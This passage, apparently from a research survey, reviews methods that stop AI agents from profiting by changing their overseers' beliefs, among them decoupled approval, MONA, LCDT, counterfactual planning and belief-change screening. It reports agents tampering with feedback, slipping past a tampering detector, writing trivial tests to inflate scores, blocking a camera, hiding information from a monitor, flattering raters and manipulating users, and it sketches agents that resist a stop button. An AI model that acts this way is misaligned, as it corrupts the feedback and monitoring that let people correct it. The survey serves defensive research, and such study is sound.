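$$E[\nabla_w\log\pi_w(q\mid s)] = \sum_q \pi_w(q\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_w\pi_w(q\mid s)}{\pi_w(q\mid s)} = \nabla_w \sum_q \pi_w(q\mid s) = \nabla_w 1 = 0.$$

On average, the corruption therefore has no effect on what the agent learns. If the supervisor instead scored the action the agent carried out, $q$ and $a$ would be the same. The corruption term would then equal $\nabla_w E[c(a)]$, and training would favour whatever actions inflated the score most.

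To illustrate the difference, suppose an honest reply deserves a score of 1 and a flattering reply deserves 0, but flattery makes the supervisor add 10 points to the next score they give. Uesato and colleagues use the same numbers for two abstract actions. The table gives the average scores when the agent chooses each kind of reply half the time.

| Reply the supervisor scores | Same reply carried out and scored | Decoupled, flattery raises every score | Decoupled, flattery raises only scores for flattery |
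|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Flattering | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the middle column, flattery puts the supervisor in a generous mood, which benefits both kinds of reply equally, so the honest one keeps its one-point lead. In the last column, flattery persuades the supervisor that a good assistant should flatter. The corruption now depends on the query as well as the action, so the product above no longer holds and flattery wins.

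Uesato and colleagues call actions of this second kind "self-aggrandizing". Their assumption rules out such actions, but they acknowledge that it is probably too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent chooses these actions rarely enough. In the example, honest replies have the advantage as long as the agent flatters less than 10% of the time. But that calculation assumes the effect of flattery wears off after one score. If the supervisor stays convinced, a single flattering reply could give every later flattering query an advantage.

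When people's beliefs change, they often come to favour a particular kind of output. Someone who has read a panda post and grown fond of pandas will approve of more panda posts, but not of cat posts. Decoupled approval is therefore better suited to an agent that improves people's mood than to one that changes their tastes or standards.

Independence can also fail across training steps. The agent draws its two actions independently at each step, but both depend on its current policy, which changes during training. Over many steps, the agent asks about flattery more often in periods when it also flatters, so flattery and high scores become correlated. This correlation doesn't affect the policy-gradient method above, because that method's expected update is correct at every step, but it caused failures in a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score.

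Uesato and colleagues fixed the Q-learning version by giving more weight to queries that the agent seldom makes. They ran each method 100 times on the two abstract actions and counted the runs in which the learner favoured the right action more than 80% of the time. This happened in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and none when the learner received scores for the actions it carried out.

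The researchers also tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D environment that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks, so an agent can raise its score by pushing or throwing them. In the main task, the agent must collect small apples and then open a door to reach a large one. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

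| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

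The last row is a baseline for accidental disturbances, because that agent gains nothing by moving the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this baseline. But most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval and having the agent maximise only its immediate score. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

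The detector caught all the tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

These experiments concern reward tampering, since the agents could move the blocks but could not influence the supervisor's opinions. A neural network trained on the true rewards provided the approval. The agents also needed around 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise directly.

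A human supervisor would have a harder job because they would have to predict the consequences of actions they never see carried out, a difficulty that Uesato and colleagues recognise. Systems that produce text pose a further problem. A supervisor can judge a proposal to push a block without anyone pushing it, but they have to read a proposed argument to judge it, so the query influences them much as the action would have.

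### Moving agents between groups of people

Context swapping moves existing agents between groups of people, whereas the new-agent rule gives the same people a new agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotate them among the copies. A recommender that has made its users easier to predict then moves to other users before it can benefit, and another recommender takes its place.

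The method is meant to address a problem that could also affect the new-agent rule. A learner that considers only its immediate reward has no incentive to change users for later gain, but a process that selects among learners can restore that incentive. Population-based training, for example, regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. Cooperation stands for the unwanted behaviour because the learner gives up reward now to get more later. Learners trained only on immediate reward almost always refused to cooperate, as intended. When the researchers added population-based training with large populations, the learners often cooperated.

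Context swapping reduced cooperation to near its original level in most versions of the game. The exceptions had small populations and very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method works by giving the benefit of each cooperative move to a competitor, which makes the learner that cooperated less likely to be copied.

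Context swapping did not work when Krueger and colleagues tested it in a simulated news recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. When combined with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the groups of users become less alike, so a recommender that has adapted to one group may do badly with the next. Another possible reason is that similar recommenders change their users in similar ways, so each one may be moved to users who have already changed in its favour.

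The same kind of selection could weaken the new-agent rule. Suppose a company runs several series of RLHF agents, each with its own raters and a new agent in every round. After five rounds, it keeps the series whose latest agent gets the highest approval. No agent gains from its own influence, but the company favours any series whose early agents made their raters easier to please. Rotating the raters among the series would reduce this advantage, unless all the agents influenced people in the same way.

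### Repeated feedback in practice

The term "online RLHF" doesn't specify whether developers follow the rule. *RLHF Deciphered* describes rounds in which people annotate the updated policy's outputs, and developers then retrain the reward model and train the policy. This could mean training a new policy or continuing to train the old one, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulated-user experiments.

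Some online training doesn't involve new human feedback. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that open-source developers usually can't afford to collect it during training. They instead fit a preference model to existing public datasets and use it to score each new round of outputs. This satisfies the rule because the system in training has no raters to influence. But the preference model can still reward whatever persuaded the people who produced those datasets.

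Consumer products are harder to classify. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update used ratings from people who were already using ChatGPT. If developers train the existing model further, those ratings reward a direct continuation of the system that influenced the raters. The update fits the rule more clearly if developers start from an earlier model that has never talked to users. In Anthropic's procedure, by contrast, every round started from a model that had already chatted with crowdworkers and written the replies in the first set of comparisons. The causal diagram doesn't specify how much of a model has to change before it counts as a new agent.

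Continuously training a model on a user's ratings would break the rule outright, because the person who read the model's first reply would then reward the same model for its second. To comply, a company would have to save the ratings for a later model, so when a user reported a mistake, the model that made it wouldn't learn from the correction.

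## Agents that do not plan through people's reactions

Replacing the agent or its raters is impractical when the same people have to work with the same system for a long time, as in a shared project. A designer can instead keep the same people and change how the agent plans, or which results are credited to each action during training. The aim is to give the agent no reason to change what someone believes now in order to benefit from their reaction later.

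### Approval now instead of reward later

Researchers at Google DeepMind published one such training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), in January 2025. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with MONA co-developer David Lindner, describes the method as optimising actions myopically against a person's sense of whether those actions are generally good. The optimisation is myopic because training adjusts each action only in response to its immediate score. That score includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, which makes the approval non-myopic.

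At step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, can give later rewards less weight. MONA replaces the whole sum of later rewards with the overseer's estimate, $r^A$, and adds it to the immediate reward, $r^I$:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

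An assistant's first message might persuade the overseer that confident answers are usually right, which then raises the score of its second message. Ordinary training credits the first message with part of that score, through the path $a_1 \to \theta^*_2 \to r_2$. Under MONA, $r_2$ counts only towards the second message, so this path no longer contributes to the first message's objective. If the first message changes the overseer's standards anyway, training will still favour second messages that take advantage of the change.

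An action can still affect the agent's reward through the overseer's immediate judgement of it. *MONA* acknowledges that the agent still has an incentive to make a rater think an action will turn out well. It calls this single-step reward hacking and gives sycophancy in individual replies as an example that the method cannot solve.

The effect of this training therefore depends on what counts as a step. The research assistant from the earlier example might show a rater three correct claims from a news site in one message, then cite the site for its conclusion in the next. Training credits the first message for making the second more convincing if both form one step, but not if each is a separate step. The MONA paper advises making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

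MONA also allows some reward for teaching. For example, an assistant that shows a rater how to spot a statistical error can get immediate credit if the overseer considers the lesson useful.

### What the experiments tested

In the experiment closest to belief tampering, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, influenced the standard used to judge its own work. It first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score depended on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Because the model already solved such problems too well for training to show much improvement, they told it that it was a "bad programmer".

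Ten models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores for both. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained models had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the repeated test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so the program could return its input unchanged. This made the program eight characters shorter and reduced its length penalty by 0.016 points.

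The MONA models wrote more varied tests and a program that actually sorted the list. They scored lower on the training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests. Their first-step reward did not favour varied tests over trivial ones, so the variety presumably came from the model's existing tendencies. MONA prevented training from replacing those tendencies with worse ones.

A simpler experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push in both and score 2 points before the cost of its moves. The intended reward function deducted a point for the second box, so the same behaviour was worth zero.

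A MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps, it increasingly learned to block the camera. One agent started with a policy that always exploited the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. This suggests that the method changes what training rewards as well as which strategies the agent happens to try.

In another task, ordinary training led a model to pass forbidden information to its own next step without alerting a monitor, but training with MONA did not.

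These results support the claim about later rewards, but none of the experiments included a person whose beliefs could change. The approval in the grid was also unusually good because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already performed the task as intended. They then added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer. With larger errors, the agent often needed a longer horizon to do the task well, although some horizons still gave strong performance without the exploit.

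### Judging an action without seeing its outcome

The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. The researchers tried a version in which a frozen model completed the task after the agent's action, and the result determined the approval. Multi-step reward hacking returned because the agent could still gain by steering the frozen model, even though it had no reason to cooperate with its own future self.

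*MONA* warns that if overseers finish the task themselves and score the result, the agent also gains by nudging them towards choices that complete an exploit. The paper's safer alternative is for overseers to predict how useful an action will be without observing what follows.

This advice conflicts with a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) for reducing deception within a single reply, which is to show overseers the simulated outcomes of an AI's actions before they give feedback. In the simulated booking conversations, a user who had learned there was no ticket would presumably have rated the false confirmation poorly. But once outcomes affect the score, the agent can again be rewarded for changing the people who help produce them. The MONA researchers prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and use scalable oversight to catch deception within a step.

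Even accurate foresight doesn't help if the overseer wants the wrong thing. In the cat and panda example, suppose the overseer cares only about clicks and knows that a panda post will change the user's taste. Showing a panda post first brings an expected 0.4 clicks immediately and 1.6 later, for a total of 2.0. Showing a cat post first and then pandas brings 1.3. If the overseer bases its approval on expected later clicks, with the two being equal, the MONA recommender starts with pandas, just as an ordinary one would.

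An overseer who doesn't foresee the change in taste might expect the remaining four posts to be about cats. The total is then 0.97 for starting with a cat and 0.78 for starting with a panda, so the recommender chooses the cat. The overseer doesn't have to detect the manipulation, as long as the approval doesn't reward it.

The researchers prove that a MONA agent does as well as possible on the original reward function if the approval equals the best achievable future reward. This helps people only when that function represents what they want, which the count of clicks in the same example does not.

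MONA usually reduces performance somewhat when the approval is less than ideal. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. A human overseer probably would not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have trouble learning such a move. The agent can still outperform human experts. If the approval measures how well an expert would do from each resulting position, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as that expert.

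The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring instead. They also don't guarantee that MONA prevents all multi-step exploits, because an action that looks good immediately may happen to set one up. Extending the horizon doesn't always improve performance either. In one of their small examples, an agent that optimises one step earns 91 points, while one that optimises two steps loses 91.

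### Deciding as if nobody will respond

While MONA changes what training rewards, Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, change the agent's decision rule. They start from causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the best expected causal consequences. Under their "lonely" version, LCDT, the agent decides as if its action cannot affect other agents' decisions or its own later ones.

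Before each choice, the agent modifies its causal model of the world by cutting the last link in every path from its own decision to another decision. To predict what people will do, it uses a fixed assumption about how likely it is to take each of its actions, so its predictions don't depend on the action it is considering. The cuts apply only while it decides, so it can still learn from experience how people respond.

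Suppose a robot gains 10 points if a door opens. A person nearby opens the door 90% of the time if the robot asks politely, 99% of the time if it falsely shouts that there is a fire, and 10% of the time if it says nothing. The robot loses 1 point if it speaks. It can also force the door open, which always works but loses it 6 points.

| Action | Expected points, ordinary agent | LCDT agent that assumes it asks half the time and otherwise says nothing | LCDT agent that assumes it says nothing |
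|---|---|---|---|
| Ask politely | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Shout "fire" | 8.9 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Say nothing | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Force the door | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The ordinary agent lies. The LCDT agents don't, because they expect the same response from the person whatever they say. They don't ask politely either, because silence scores one point more than asking under any fixed assumption. An LCDT agent that assumes it asks half the time puts the chance of the door opening at 50%, so it stays silent and expects 5 points, although silence actually earns 1. The other LCDT agent forces the door.

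Shimi and Hubinger admit that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a person to open a door. It also cannot teach or coordinate, since an explanation or a proposed plan is useful only if someone responds to it. LCDT removes the causal link that learning from human judgement needs, because if the agent's goal is a person's approval, every answer has the same expected value and the agent has no reason to prefer a good one.

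In their view, such agents could still be useful as simulators. An agent could predict what a careful human adviser would say and give that answer, without having to influence anyone. Their main example is an idealised adviser made of simulated people who can consult further simulated people. An ordinary agent might alter its internal model of this adviser to make the answers easier to predict, but an LCDT agent has no reason to, because it treats the adviser's decisions as beyond its influence.

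### Objections to LCDT

The rule works only if the agent's model marks people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent, there is no link to cut and manipulation becomes worthwhile again. Shimi and Hubinger hope that capable models will learn the concept of an agent by themselves. They also suggest training the system to imitate how people identify agents, because people tend to err on the safe side by seeing agency in too many things.

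Even if every person is correctly marked, the agent can interfere with the results of their choices. A commenter on the post gave the example of an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons when a person is about to press one. The person still presses the same button, but it now does something different. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so overseers should notice it during training. The commenter agreed that the agent wouldn't hide the swap, but pointed out that it would have no reason to reveal it either. Developers would correct the interference they noticed, and the cases they missed would remain.

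The agent's model can also contradict itself when the agent's action removes an option that someone else had. If the agent burns a person's kite, its model still gives the same probability that the person will steer the kite to the left, so it contains both a destroyed kite and someone flying it. Hubinger was willing to accept this because the contradiction exists only while the agent decides and doesn't prevent it from learning or simulating. The critic replied that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would expect its future decisions to continue unchanged.

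Long-term planning depends on what the agent assumes about its own future. If it assumes it will do nothing after the current step, it has little reason to gather information or begin a longer task. If it assumes it will keep working, it may start building a paperclip factory, expecting to finish it later. Shimi called the loss of planning ability a fair concern and again said simulation was the better use.

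### Planning in a deliberately altered model

An LCDT agent makes its decisions in a model that misrepresents how people respond. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) develops a broader approach to designing such agents. The agent learns about the real environment, which Holtman calls the learning world, and uses what it learns to build a planning world that differs from it in chosen ways. It finds the best action in the planning world and performs that action in the real one.

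Holtman illustrates this with an agent whose owners can update its reward function through an input terminal. At first, the function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that always returns a reward of $10^{10000}$. An agent with an accurate model enters the new function, because it gets nothing at the first step but an enormous reward at the next. Even a 1% chance of success would give the agent enough incentive to fight anyone guarding the terminal.

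In the altered model, the terminal's present signal determines the reward at every future step, as under current-reward-function optimisation, so the agent makes the 10 paperclips. The owners can still update the reward function through the real terminal, and the agent then plans with the new function.

The same procedure can cover other variables, which in principle could include a person's trust in a news site. The designer draws the planning world as a causal diagram, finds every path from the agent's decisions through the chosen variable to the agent's reward, and deletes or redirects arrows until no such path remains.

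Holtman calls the resulting incentive suppressed because the agent may have another reason to control the same thing. The altered model removes direct incentives, but indirect ones can remain. In his example, an agent's stop button has no effect in the planning world, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing people from pressing it. But the planning world still contains people who could help make paperclips, and the agent might find that threats would persuade them. If they would give in more readily without access to the button, the agent would plan to block their access.

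Physical objects can create indirect incentives too. The paperclip agent has no incentive to influence the signal the terminal will send, but it could still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a nearby supply of metal that is easier to obtain. This makes the terminal a poor source of metal without requiring the agent to value it.

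The modelled people also react to the altered world. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work, people in a planning world without a working terminal attacked the agent, which affected its real-world behaviour in complicated ways. Changing one part of the model can therefore distort what the agent expects people to think and do. Holtman concludes that powerful agents would need several independent safeguards, since their learned models may also be wrong in ways the designer didn't intend.

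In a comment on the LCDT post, Holtman classed LCDT as a form of counterfactual planning but said it produces a stranger model than his own examples do. His planning worlds usually change only the agent's software and leave the rest of the physical world as it is, whereas people in an LCDT model may carry on as if an event in front of them had not happened.

### What each design needs to know about beliefs

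| Design | What the designer must supply | How the agent can still gain through beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step without seeing its outcome | By misleading the overseer about the current step |
| LCDT | A causal model that marks every person as an agent | By influencing people whom the model fails to mark |
| Counterfactual planning | A causal model that contains the chosen belief and its effects on the reward | Through beliefs that the designer left in the plan |

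MONA requires the least knowledge of how beliefs work. Its designer doesn't need to list the rater's beliefs, because no change in them can increase the reward for an earlier message. However, the overseer must know the subject well enough to judge the current message.

LCDT doesn't need a list of beliefs either, because it cuts the links from the agent's actions to a person's decisions without changing anything inside the model of the person. However, an LCDT agent assumes that neither an honest explanation nor a selective one can change what the rater will do.

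Counterfactual planning can be more selective. A designer could hold the rater's trust in the site constant while letting the assistant benefit from informing them about particular claims. But this brings back the problem of dividing beliefs. Holding all of the rater's reactions constant avoids that problem, but again leaves the assistant with no reason to explain anything.

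## Predicting and screening belief changes before they happen

A designer who cannot stop an agent from gaining by changing people's beliefs could still try to find out what change a message would cause, so that someone can refuse it beforehand. Under the 2022 version of the principle, people would read a written summary before the message itself. Other researchers train models to predict how people will change, or use a model of a rater's mistaken beliefs to interpret that rater's ratings.

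### Reading a description of the argument first

The 2022 proposal places a second model between the agent and the person who judges its work:

1. The agent writes an argument or some other message.
2. The second model writes a short summary of the belief change that the agent seems to intend.
3. The person reads the summary and decides whether they would want that change.
4. If they would, they read the message and give feedback. If not, they ignore it.

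The person's decision replaces the division of beliefs that a path-specific objective requires.

The core assumption is that judging a description of a belief change affects a person less than judging the argument behind it. For example, someone may notice that a friend's politics have become more extreme since the friend started reading articles from a malicious recommender, but they are unlikely to adopt the same politics unless they read the articles too. The proposal's guess is that training the second model would not be much harder than training a model to summarise books. Reading and judging a summary would probably take about as long as judging the message, so the time required from humans would roughly double.

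The assumption is plausible for flattery and emotional pressure, which lose much of their force when described, but less so for evidence. For example, the research assistant reports three claims that a news site got right and omits three that it got wrong. If a summary includes only the prediction that the answer will increase the rater's trust in the site, the rater can't tell whether the increase is justified. If the summary also includes the fact that the site was right three times, a rater who believes this will go from 50% to 85% confidence in the site, just as if they had read the answer. To protect the rater, the summary would have to include the three failures, which aren't in the answer.

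The third step is also a problem because it tests whether a belief change is welcome, and a welcome belief may be false. In the simulated booking conversations, an accurate summary of the false confirmation would be "this reply will convince you that you have a ticket". Anyone who wanted to travel would accept that change. Conversely, shareholders who care only about profit might decline a truthful report that would convince them their company contributes to global warming. People judge the summary using their existing beliefs, so screening preserves mistaken beliefs as well as sound ones.

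The screen also doesn't remove the causal path from the agent to its reward. The message affects the summary, the summary affects whether the person reads the message, and the message can then change their beliefs and their rating. The proposal doesn't specify how to score a message that someone declines. If a declined message gets no reward, the agent can gain by writing messages that produce reassuring summaries.

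The agent may also lack any intention that the second model could summarise. The chatbot, for example, may only have linked a favourite colour to a rewarded reply. Asking such an agent to explain itself would not solve the problem, since its stated reason could be unrelated to its behaviour.

### Warnings during a manipulative conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a related idea, warnings that appear during a conversation instead of before it. They had 488 people in the United States ask for advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging someone who asked about managing money to make high-risk decisions.

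About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of how the tactic might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve. The other participants talked to the same chatbot without warnings.

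People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. People with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, although only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives and about 40% offered no resistance. The warnings seem to have changed how people received the advice even when they didn't argue with it.

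This gives the core assumption some support, since people could read descriptions of the manipulation without moving much further towards its aim. But the warnings began only after people had read the first replies, and they told people the chatbot might be working against them. A neutral summary of an intended belief change would give people less reason for suspicion. Smith and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of forewarning and similar methods, which found small to moderate increases in resistance to persuasion. They also cite research in which disclosing an adviser's bias backfired, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

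Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings helped people tell good advice from bad. A mistaken warning might make people reject honest advice just as readily.

The accuracy of the labels also depended on unusual access to the chatbot's plans. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write down which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and DISARM took its labels from this plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the tactics from the replies alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. Developers could require an agent to write such a plan during training, but the agent would have a reason to write a misleading one if an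 honest plan lowered its reward.

A pilot study with 12 people suggests that the extra reading is a practical problem too. Participants rarely used a panel that listed every tactic found so far, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. Developers can pay raters to read a summary of every message, but ordinary users may skip the summaries.

### Simulating how a recommender would change its users

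A belief dynamics model predicts the effect of a message, whatever the agent intended. Carroll and colleagues developed one for recommender systems so that a company could estimate, before deploying a new recommender, how it would change users.

Companies already have records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on such records to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. Because the records don't contain preferences, the researchers also need a choice model, an assumed formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to choose each item. If $h_t$ is the user's history, $s_{t+1}$ the next set of items and $u_{t+1}$ the user's preferences, the predicted probability of choosing item $x_{t+1}$ is

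$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},h_t)=\sum_{u_{t+1}}P(x_{t+1}\mid u_{t+1},s_{t+1})\,P(u_{t+1}\mid h_t).$$

The choice model supplies the first factor, and the network learns the second by predicting the recorded choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to the simulated user. They then draw a choice from these probabilities, add it to the history and repeat.

They then compare the predicted preferences with two "safe shifts", which are ways preferences could develop that they trust not to be especially harmful. In one, the user keeps their original preferences. In the other, preferences develop as they would with random recommendations. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which measure how well the chosen items suit the user's actual preferences and each of the two safe alternatives.

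Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users who tend to adopt preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. The network learned from 7,500 ten-step histories. The table shows results for recommenders that planned ahead and trained only on the learned model, as a real company's recommender might. The true scores come from the program that generated the artificial users.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | No penalty, true score | No penalty, model's estimate | With penalty, true score | With penalty, model's estimate |
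|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's actual preferences at each step | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Their original preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Preferences developed with random recommendations | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

Without the penalty, the recommended items suited the preferences users ended up with but suited their original preferences badly. The penalty largely corrected this but modestly reduced engagement. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it was much less accurate about the unpenalised one, which changed people more. It estimated that this recommender's items would suit users' undisturbed preferences reasonably well (1.48), when they suited them poorly (−1.83). An agent that trains against such a model could learn to exploit such errors.

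The penalty doesn't remove the incentive to change preferences, because one of the three scores still rises when users become easier to satisfy. In the cat and panda example, adding the clicks expected under the user's original opinion to the actual clicks gives pandas 2.66 and cats 1.94, so the recommender would still choose pandas. The clicks expected under the original opinion would need more than about 3.3 times the weight of the actual clicks before the recommender chose cats. But a heavy penalty, like impact measures in general, also discourages legitimate changes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

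### Collecting the data

The 2022 version of the principle avoids relying on belief dynamics models because suitable data is unlikely to exist for many kinds of belief. Recommender companies have long records of clicks, but nobody has a comparable record of how raters' standards change after thousands of persuasive answers. To collect one, researchers might have to expose people to the manipulation they want to prevent.

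Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) show in *The Hidden Puppet Master* that researchers can collect some of this data with safeguards. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o. In some versions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They consented to the study but learned of any hidden aim only afterwards, and the researchers avoided illegal or extreme subjects. The data therefore leaves out the most dangerous kinds of manipulation. It also covers only the immediate effect.

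The researchers then gave each conversation and initial rating to four language models, which predicted the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the models could partly predict who would change their rating and in which direction. They were much worse at predicting the size of the change. GPT-4o's predictions were off by about 14 points on average and the other models' by 15 to 17, while predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 16. Information about people's backgrounds and personalities didn't consistently improve the predictions.

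A screening model would have a harder task because it must predict a message's effect before seeing the person's reply. Recognising manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for this prediction. When Shen and colleagues applied existing detectors to the same conversations, most of the detectors' outputs were almost unrelated to the size of the belief change. The best predictor, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A summary could therefore correctly warn someone about flattery but give them little idea of how much the flattery would affect them.

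A better belief dynamics model could also help people who want to manipulate others. A developer could use its predictions to screen out persuasive messages, but could also use them to train a system to produce such messages, as in the earlier experiment on political persuasion.

### Working out what a mistaken rating means

A developer can also model what raters believe after seeing the agent's work and use that model to correct their ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a theory of this approach that separates what a rater values from what the rater believes the system has done. Its examples include a robot hand and a program with a security vulnerability.

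In simplified notation, let $r$ list the value the rater gives to each feature of an output. The matrix $E$ records the features that the rater believes each output has, and $\Lambda$ records the features it really has. The rater's scores $\tilde g$ and the scores they would give if they knew the facts, $g$, are then

$$\tilde g=Er,\qquad g=\Lambda r.$$

Suppose a rater gives 10 points to a short program that works and 10 to a longer one that works but contains a vulnerability they don't notice. Developers can't tell from these scores how much the rater minds vulnerabilities. If the rater then gives 4 points to a short program with an obvious vulnerability, the developers can infer that the rater deducts 6 points for a vulnerability and correct the longer program's score to 4.

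Lang and Forré describe the ambiguity that remains when the ratings don't contain enough information, and prove when it disappears. In this notation, the developers can recover every corrected score if and only if every $r$ with $Er=0$ also has $\Lambda r=0$. This means that any difference in values that would change an informed rater's scores must also change at least one of the uninformed rater's scores.

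With an accurate belief model, the agent would gain nothing by hiding the vulnerability, because the rater's false belief would no longer affect the reward. The rater doesn't have to find every vulnerability, but must have shown how much they dislike the ones they do find. Someone or something else still has to know that the longer program has a vulnerability and that the rater missed it. Lang and Forré propose building the belief models from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. The agent could still gain by causing mistakes that the belief model failed to recognise. The calculation also takes the rater's values as given, so it would not correct for a rater who had come to like pandas or to accept insecure code. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how accurate such a belief model could be for real raters.

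### Behaviour with more than one explanation

A person's mistaken beliefs are difficult to learn from their behaviour, because the same behaviour may have several explanations. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses between options, each with an unknown chance of success. The user learns from the results but may misperceive them. An AI system sees only the choices and tries to tell whether the user is biased.

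For example, suppose two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time. A biased user recognises every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes, so the options seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 60% and 80% of the time would choose in the same way, given the same initial beliefs. Biechy and colleagues prove that when a bias is constant like this, no method based on choices alone can reliably do better than guessing, however many choices it uses.

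The proof depends on the system not knowing the true results. A developer who knew that the options succeeded 20% and 60% of the time could often detect the bias. Detection is therefore easier for tasks with known answers, such as programs with reliable tests, than for matters of taste or judgement.

Confirmation bias behaves differently because it depends on what the person already believes. In the model of Biechy and colleagues, the more confident the user is in an option, the more likely they are to misread its failures as successes. Such a user has some positive probability of staying with an inferior option forever. To detect the bias, the system can make a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually abandon it, while a sufficiently confident biased user will probably continue. It remains an open question whether anyone could detect confirmation bias just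 by watching the user's choices.

The test deliberately gives people false results, so it raises an objection similar to the one against collecting data on manipulation. It also identifies only some biases. A user who always recognises failures but overlooks some successes would respond to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would.

These results matter for Carroll and colleagues' method because accurate predictions of clicks don't prove that a model has identified the right preferences behind them. Carroll and colleagues found that a somewhat inaccurate choice model still gave good results, but they could check this only because they had simulated the users and knew the users' preferences.

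### Helpers that advise the evaluator

Scalable oversight is an alternative to predicting a rater's mistakes and correcting them afterwards. In it, a helper agent advises the rater before they give a score. Two versions of this approach are debate between AI systems and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems.

Ward and colleagues identified an incentive for the agent to deceive the helper, which arises because the agent's behaviour affects the helper's advice and that advice affects the feedback. The agent might gain by writing an error that the helper is unlikely to notice, or by persuading the helper that a misleading answer is sound. The same analysis applies to the second model in the 2022 proposal, which is also a kind of helper.

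Training against an imperfect helper can favour behaviour that the helper fails to detect, as happened with the screening model in Williams and colleagues' booking conversations. Researchers in scalable oversight don't yet know whether weaker systems can reliably supervise more capable ones.

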